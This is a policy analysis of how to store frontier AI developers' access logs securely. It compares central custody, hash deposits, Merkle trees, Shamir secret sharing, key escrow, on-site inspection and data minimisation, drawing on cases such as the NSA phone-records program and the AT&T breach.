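The United States has already moved one large set of sensitive records from central custody to several holders. The NSA collected records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls and kept them for five years, under a program that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

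In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended this bulk collection in late November. The records stayed with the telephone carriers, which already kept them for business reasons. To see any, the NSA had to give a court a specific search term, such as a suspect's number. It could then obtain the records of that number's contacts and of their contacts.

The carriers did not keep the records safe. In July 2024 AT&T announced that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, about 110 million people, mostly from six months in 2022. They took the data from AT&T's account with Snowflake, a cloud-storage company, in a campaign that may have exposed about 165 of Snowflake's customers. A US soldier later pleaded guilty to charges over stolen phone records. Prosecutors said he had tried to sell stolen information to what he believed was a foreign intelligence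 service. Separately, Salt Typhoon obtained call records and information from carriers' wiretap systems.

The hackers could have taken these records from the carriers even under the old program, because the carriers held them before 2015 too. Congress removed only the NSA's second copy, so these breaches don't show that it chose the wrong custodian. No public evidence shows that outsiders stole the NSA's collection, although Snowden's leak and the publication of stolen NSA hacking tools from 2016 onward showed that the agency could lose secrets.

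Splitting the records also limited the size of the loss. If the NSA had still held five years of records from every carrier in 2024, an intruder could have taken ten times as many months of data as the hackers took from AT&T. If AT&T handled a third of all calls, that would have been about 30 times as many records and, with a = 1.5, roughly 160 times the harm. The carriers' arrangement would be worse only if they suffered many more breaches than the NSA.

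The comparison is imperfect because foreign hacking became more capable between 2015 and 2024, and because the public learns about breaches at telephone companies more often than about breaches at the NSA. The agency also kept accumulating copies of call records by requesting them from carriers. In 2017 it obtained 534 million records while pursuing only 40 targets. The next year it began deleting everything it had received under the new system, after finding that carriers had sent it some records it had no right to have. An AI overseer that could request extracts from developers' logs would also build up an archive unless it deleted what it no longer needed.

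### Anderson's case against large databases

Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at the University of Cambridge, spent much of his career opposing large central databases. In his 1996 security policy for the British Medical Association, he argued that the risk of improper disclosure depends on the value of the information and the number of people who can see it. Bringing medical records together increases both. A receptionist at a local doctor's practice might misuse a few thousand files, whereas a corrupt user of a national system might be able to search millions.

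Anderson later argued that a database cannot be large, convenient and secure at once. If many people can use it easily, some of them will leak or lose the data, but if designers restrict access tightly, the database no longer does its job. He was thinking of systems such as ContactPoint, a government directory of about 11 million children in England, intended for more than 300,000 professionals. The government closed it in 2010.

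The number of readers can matter as much as the quality of the software. If each reader has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of leaking the records, an archive with 300 readers has a 26 percent chance of a leak each year, compared with 2 percent for one with 20 readers. An archive of access logs might well need no more than 20 readers. It would also be small compared with a national medical system, so two of Anderson's three conditions might be easier to meet.

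Supporters of central custody can also reply that a specialized custodian could afford better defenses. Five holders that each spend $2 million a year on protecting logs need five security teams, while one custodian could spend $10 million on a single around-the-clock team. If a is 1.5, pooling the budgets would reduce the expected loss as long as each doubling of spending cut the chance of a breach by more than 29 percent. If each doubling cut it by only 20 percent, the custodian's risk would fall from 5 percent to about 3 percent, and the expected loss would still be lower with five separate holders.

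Nobody knows how much protection doubling spending buys. The Defense Department had more than a thousand times OPM's cybersecurity budget in 2015, yet a decade later it left personnel data on three million people open to unauthorized users for nine months. Unlike small medical practices, frontier developers are also rich and have to build strong defenses for their model weights anyway, so a custodian would gain less of an advantage over them by specializing.

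A dedicated archive could have advantages that do not depend on its budget. It could run on its own network, with no email or web browsing, and accept new entries without letting the sender read old ones. These advantages would last only while the archive's job stayed narrow. Tax investigators, congressional committees and allied governments might find uses for a record of who works with the most capable AI. If the custodian gave them accounts, the archive's 20 readers could become 300, and it would become the kind of database that Anderson warned about.

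## Ways of keeping access logs that leave less to steal

An outside body can check an AI developer's access log without keeping a copy that a thief could read. It can store fingerprints of the log, hold an encrypted copy that it cannot open alone, or send inspectors to read the log at the developer's offices. The developer can also record less.

### Depositing hashes

The developer can keep the readable log itself and give the custodian only hashes, the short fingerprints that change whenever the data do.

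Suppose a log has four entries, E1 to E4, and E3 is J. Marsden's session with the unreleased model K-7. To build a hash chain, the developer applies a hash function H to each entry together with the previous result:

- h1 = H(E1)
- h2 = H(E2, h1)
- h3 = H(E3, h2)
- h4 = H(E4, h3)

The developer sends h4 to the custodian. If R. Halloran, who approved the session, later puts another name in E3, h3 changes and so does h4. An investigator who recalculates the chain will get an h4 that doesn't match the custodian's and know that someone has changed the log. But to check Marsden's entry this way, the investigator also has to read every entry after it.

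A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

- Left = H(H(E1), H(E2))
- Right = H(H(E3), H(E4))
- Root = H(Left, Right)

The custodian stores the root, which is 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256 function. To prove that E3 is genuine, the developer shows the investigator E3, the hash of E4, and Left. The investigator hashes E3, combines the result with the hash of E4 to get Right, combines Left and Right, and compares the result with the custodian's root. He sees only Marsden's session. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for the actions of AI agents, cites a finding by Crosby and Wallach that a proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 kilobytes.

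These methods have long been used outside AI. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates.

A thief who broke into the custodian's systems would get a list of random-looking numbers. If five developers each deposited a root hash every hour, the list would grow by about 1.4 megabytes a year. The developers should deposit on a fixed schedule, because if they sent a root hash after every hundred entries, the thief could see when they were busy. Depositing hashes avoids creating a second readable copy of the log, though the developer's own copy would be as exposed as before.

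The main weakness is that the developer can delete entries. If it destroys Marsden's entry, the custodian can show that something is missing but cannot restore it. The deposited hash then proves only that a record existed, a limit that *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) acknowledges in its own system. A company might prefer a fine for losing an entry to the consequences of showing it, so the penalty would have to be severe. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once drives, which prevent files from being overwritten, and copies in several distant places. The same measures would protect a log from deletion, but each readable copy would give thieves another target.

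### What deposited hashes detect

Bindschaedler and his co-authors tested their system by tampering with ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone detected nine of the edits. It missed the change to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. With Merkle trees added, the system detected all ten.

The researchers also tried a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version was consistent on its own, so they could not detect the fraud from the chain or the trees until they compared them with roots deposited outside. These results mostly follow from the mathematics, so they confirm that the software works but are little evidence of how real insiders would try to get round it.

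A developer can send the roots to more than one custodian. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They concede that an ordinary timestamping service may be simpler where both sides already trust it, but the sides in a dispute over an attempted coup might not. A developer could therefore also send each root to a court, several legislators and a newspaper, which would stop a government custodian from helping the developer substitute a false log.

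Hashes have the same limits as any tamper-evident log. They cannot reveal sessions that were never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest catching these by passing every action through hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this. Hashes also cannot expose a false entry that an intruder wrote after taking over the logging computer. A developer that deposits a root every hour can also rewrite any entries made since the last deposit.

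### Random values for guessable entries

Hashed log entries can have the same weakness as the hashed Social Security numbers in the Consolidated Audit Trail. The proof for Marsden's entry contains the hash of E4, so someone who stole the investigator's file could hash likely entries until one matched. If an entry records only the user, the model version, the safeguard setting and the starting minute, then 5,000 employees, 20 versions and four settings allow 576 million possible entries for any one day, fewer than the number of possible Social Security numbers. Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashes do not hide guessable fields in his logging system either.

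A developer can make hashed entries harder to guess by adding a long random number to each one before hashing it. A thief would then have to guess the number too, and a 128-bit number has more than 10^38 possible values. The developer stores the number beside the entry and shows both to the investigator. Each entry needs its own number, because an investigator who saw one entry would otherwise learn the number for all of them. If the developer loses an entry's number, nobody can verify that entry.

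### The measured cost of logging

Recent prototypes suggest that speed is not an obstacle. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system took about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes to record a typical action by an AI agent, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a Merkle-tree system for small devices that handled more than 130,000 entries a second and needed less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

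Beshane found that the delay depended mostly on when the system confirmed that it had made a record. Confirming while the record was still in temporary memory took 0.14 milliseconds, and the system could handle 27,193 requests a second. Waiting until the record was on disk took 16 milliseconds, and the system could handle about 242. The faster method is risky for an access log because a crash would erase the latest entries, and someone might cause a crash to hide what they had done. Hardly anyone would notice the slower method's 16-millisecond delay at the start of a session.

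If 5,000 employees each started 20 sessions a day, the developer would have to write 100,000 entries a day. At Beshane's slower rate, writing them would take about seven minutes in total, spread over the day, and sealing them all into one tree would take a tenth of a second.

The researchers measured their own systems, mostly with artificial data on a single computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues' real examples contained only 38 events, and Beshane admits that the released prototype of his earlier version did not match the performance he had claimed. But a real system could keep up with this log even if it were ten times slower.

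### Encrypted logs and a divided key

The custodian can guard against deletion by holding a full encrypted copy of the log. The developer encrypts each entry before sending it, and several independent bodies each hold a share of the key. These bodies might be a court, a legislative auditor, a safety institute, an accounting firm and the developer's own oversight board.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a key so that any chosen number of shares recovers it and one fewer reveals nothing. His method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose that any three of five holders should be able to recover the key, which is the number 7. The developer picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

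q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

and gives the holders its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three holders can work out the parabola and read off its value at zero. For those with the first three shares, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Two holders cannot recover the key, because many parabolas pass through their two points. With ordinary whole numbers, however, the shares 12 and 21 would reveal that the key is odd. Real systems therefore calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* states the theorem that, with this arithmetic, any two shares fit every possible key equally well.

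To read an entry, an investigator would need to persuade three holders to contribute their shares. The developer would not have to know about the request if the other holders kept it quiet, which matters if the suspects are the developer's own executives.

Suppose that each holder has a 10 percent chance of a breach in a year and that the breaches are independent. The chance that exactly three of the five have their shares stolen is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. Adding the chances for four and five brings the total to 0.86 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single holder of the whole key. The thief would also need the encrypted log. Requiring more shares makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose for good. The last column below assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing its share.

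| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that thieves obtain the key | Chance that nobody can recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Breaches will not be fully independent if the holders use the same software. If three shares are needed to obtain the key, and there is a 2 percent chance of a flaw that exposes every share, the chance that thieves obtain the key rises from 0.86 percent to 2.8 percent (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086). Most of the risk then comes from the common flaw, so giving the holders different software would help more than requiring a fourth share.

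Old shares are also dangerous. Even without a common flaw, a thief who kept every stolen share would have a 98.5 percent chance of collecting three within 20 years. The holders can reduce this chance to about 16 percent by switching each year to points on a new parabola with the same value at zero, because shares from different years cannot be combined.

The key is most exposed when the holders combine their shares on a computer, since an intruder there could copy it. A separate key for each month would limit the loss to one month's entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each event, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. However, their system leaves some metadata readable, including the time and the name of the tool. A thief would want these fields from an access log, so the developer would have to encrypt them too.

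Full encryption makes searching difficult. An investigator who wants all of Marsden's sessions can't search for his name, and might have to decrypt several months of other people's entries to find them. Routine review for suspicious patterns would be even harder, because the key holders would have to decrypt the log every time.

The custodian also can't tell whether an encrypted file contains a real log. To check, the holders could open a random sample of entries and compare it with the developer's copy. If 1 percent of the entries were faulty, a sample of 300 would include at least one 95 percent of the time, but it would almost certainly miss a single false entry. The developer should also sign each entry cryptographically so that an intruder at the custodian cannot add forged ones.

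### The objections to key escrow

Dividing the key among outsiders is a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a key so that investigators can read encrypted data. In the 1990s the US government proposed escrow for ordinary communications, using an encryption device called the Clipper Chip. It gave up the idea in 2000, under pressure from industry and some allies. When British and American officials again demanded access to encrypted messages, 15 security experts, including Ross Anderson, argued in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson et al., 2015) that such access would make everyone's data less safe.

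The experts' objection to concentrated targets also applies to access logs. Anyone who stole a key that opened everything would have the same power as the police, and the experts cited the OPM breach as an example of the harm that results when many organizations depend on one insecure institution. They had warned in 1997 that a keyholder's own employees might also abuse or leak the key. Secret sharing reduces both dangers but doesn't remove them. The experts extended their argument to systems that give officials direct access to readable data, and the objection would be stronger against a central archive of unencrypted logs than against an encrypted one.

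*Keys Under Doormats* noted that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that police wanted data too quickly for this to be practical. That objection mostly does not apply to access logs, because an inquiry into who used K-7 last May can wait a few days for three holders to agree. Investigators who suspected that someone was misusing a model at that moment could not wait, but they would do better to go straight to the developer.

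Complexity is also a smaller problem for access logs than for police access to messages, which would have involved hundreds of thousands of software developers around the world and been difficult to test because of its secrecy. Only a few companies build frontier models, so they could agree on one format, and the holders could openly practice recovering the key with invented log entries. The software could still contain flaws. Abelson and colleagues found that all the openly proposed escrow systems they knew of in the 1990s had serious ones.

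They also objected that escrow conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of deleting a key immediately after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages. An archive has to give up some of this protection because investigators may need to read its records years later. Using a new key each month and destroying each key on a fixed date would restore part of the protection.

Which countries should hold the shares is harder to settle. If American bodies held them all, European authorities might demand shares for logs that covered work in Europe, and other governments could follow. Each new holder would need to be trustworthy, because under a three-of-five rule any three holders could open the log together. Abelson and colleagues wanted anyone who proposed access rules to publish detailed technical requirements first, so that others could look for weaknesses, and this is just as sensible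 for access logs.

### Inspection on the developer's premises

Inspectors can read sensitive records without taking them away. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already works partly this way. Its *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* sets out what safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should contain. Under paragraph 8, a state may ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The state does not have to send the agency this information as long as inspectors can readily examine it there again.

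AI inspectors could work under a similar rule. The developer would keep the log, the inspectors would read entries on the developer's computers, and their agency would store only their conclusions. A thief who broke into the agency would learn which developers had passed inspection and perhaps what had worried the inspectors. To keep extracts out of the inspectors' email, the developer should provide the computers and the inspectors should leave their detailed notes on site.

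The nuclear rule covers only part of what the IAEA needs. States still send the agency regular accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors compare these with the records at each plant. A developer could likewise send monthly totals, such as the number of sessions without safeguards, and let inspectors check them against individual log entries.

Inspectors need a way to check that a log is genuine. The IAEA usually gives a week's notice of a routine visit, or 24 hours at sites with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, although it may make some visits unannounced. With a week's notice, a dishonest AI developer could rewrite a log. Nuclear inspectors can measure the material and put seals on containers, but AI inspectors can't measure a session that ended last year. They would therefore need hashes of the log deposited before the visit, or independent records such as bills for computing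 power.

States may reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the others, as long as the officials don't delay them. A developer with the same rights could see which entries the inspectors opened. But someone interested only in Marsden's session might hide that interest by asking for 200 entries chosen mostly at random.

According to Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, a state can also insist on a "black box", a commercially sensitive part of a plant that routine inspections normally leave out. If AI developers could exclude their most secret projects, inspectors might never see the sessions that mattered most. Inspectors should at least be able to count the excluded sessions and see who approved them.

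Reading logs on site also makes it harder to link records from different developers, so an inspector would probably not recognize the six officials in the earlier example as a team. The same limitation protects the officials if an inspector is a spy, because the spy could remember or copy only a small part of one company's log at a time.

The inspections would need few staff. Sending two inspectors to each of five developers for one week a month would take 120 working weeks a year, about the time of three full-time employees.

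### Storing less

Another approach is to assume that someone will eventually steal the log and to limit what it contains. This can hinder investigations that start late. If someone attacks a city's water pumps in 2031 through a flaw like those K-7 found in May 2026, the log may not show investigators who had seen the results.

**Pseudonyms.** The developer could log "user 83" instead of "Marsden" and store the list of names elsewhere. A thief with only the log would learn that someone had tested pump-control software. He might still identify the user from working hours, role and projects, especially if the code never changed. Changing the codes monthly would make this harder, but investigators would then need the list to follow one user over time. The developer might have lost that list by 2031, leaving investigators with a record of the session but no name.

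**The log could leave out prompts.** Without transcripts, a thief would not get the flaws themselves or any attack software K-7 wrote. Beshane's system stores a hash of each request instead of its text, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it may contain intellectual property. The investigators in 2031 would know that Marsden had tested pump software, but not whether K-7 had found the same flaw. If they found a transcript on an old computer, they could use a hash in the log to confirm that it was genuine.

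**Fixed deletion dates.** If entries were deleted after three years, a thief could never take more than three years of them. After 20 years of steady use, that would be 15 percent of what he could otherwise have stolen. In the earlier model, where harm grows as the number of records to the power 1.5, the theft would do only about 6 percent as much harm. But Marsden's entry would have been deleted in May 2029, leaving the investigators with nothing, and an insider who knew the rule could wait for his own entries to be deleted.

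The developer could delete some fields sooner than others, for example prompts after one year, purposes after five, and names and model versions after ten. The investigators could still see who had used K-7 and when, until the names were deleted. The developer could also keep the hash of each deleted entry so that the remaining entries still matched the deposited root.

Holders of the key to an encrypted archive can delete entries by destroying the key. If the key is split into five shares and any three can recover it, at least three holders must destroy theirs. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, deletion also requires destroying the key to the whole batch, because anyone who has it can recompute the keys to individual events. A thief who copied the entries and the key before the deadline would still have both.

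**Offline storage.** The custodian could move entries older than 90 days to drives in a vault with no network connection. An intruder on the network could then reach only about 2.5 percent of a ten-year archive. The federal courts applied the same principle when they returned to paper for sealed filings. The investigators in 2031 would get the complete entry after a day or two, if the drive still worked and someone had kept a machine to read it. The protection fails if an employee steals a drive or connects it to an infected computer.

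Of these measures, offline storage loses the least evidence. Its main drawback is the time needed to fetch a drive, whereas a name or prompt that nobody kept usually cannot be recovered.

### Comparison of the designs

The table treats each design separately, though a developer could combine several. The theft column covers theft from the outside custodian, since a thief who broke into the developer's systems could read any log the developer kept. The access times are rough estimates.

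| Design | What a thief gets from the custodian | Deletion by the developer | Forgery | Speed of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited hashes | Random-looking numbers, if each entry includes a random value | Detectable, but the entry is lost | Later changes are detectable; false original entries are not | Minutes if the developer cooperates, months if it goes to court |
| Encrypted copy with a divided key | Unreadable files, unless he also obtains enough shares | The custodian still has a copy | Later changes show up against the copy; false original entries do not | Hours or days, once three holders agree |
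| On-site inspection | Conclusions and any notes the inspectors took away | Hard to detect without deposited hashes | Hard to detect without deposited hashes | A day to a week, or at once if inspectors work on site |
| Copy with pseudonyms and no prompts | Coded users, times and models | The custodian still has the reduced copy | Later changes show up only in the fields it kept | Minutes for the entry, longer for the name |
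| Offline copy with deletion dates | Recent entries only, unless he enters the vault | The custodian has a copy until the deletion date | Later changes show up until the deletion date | Minutes for recent entries, a day or more for older ones |
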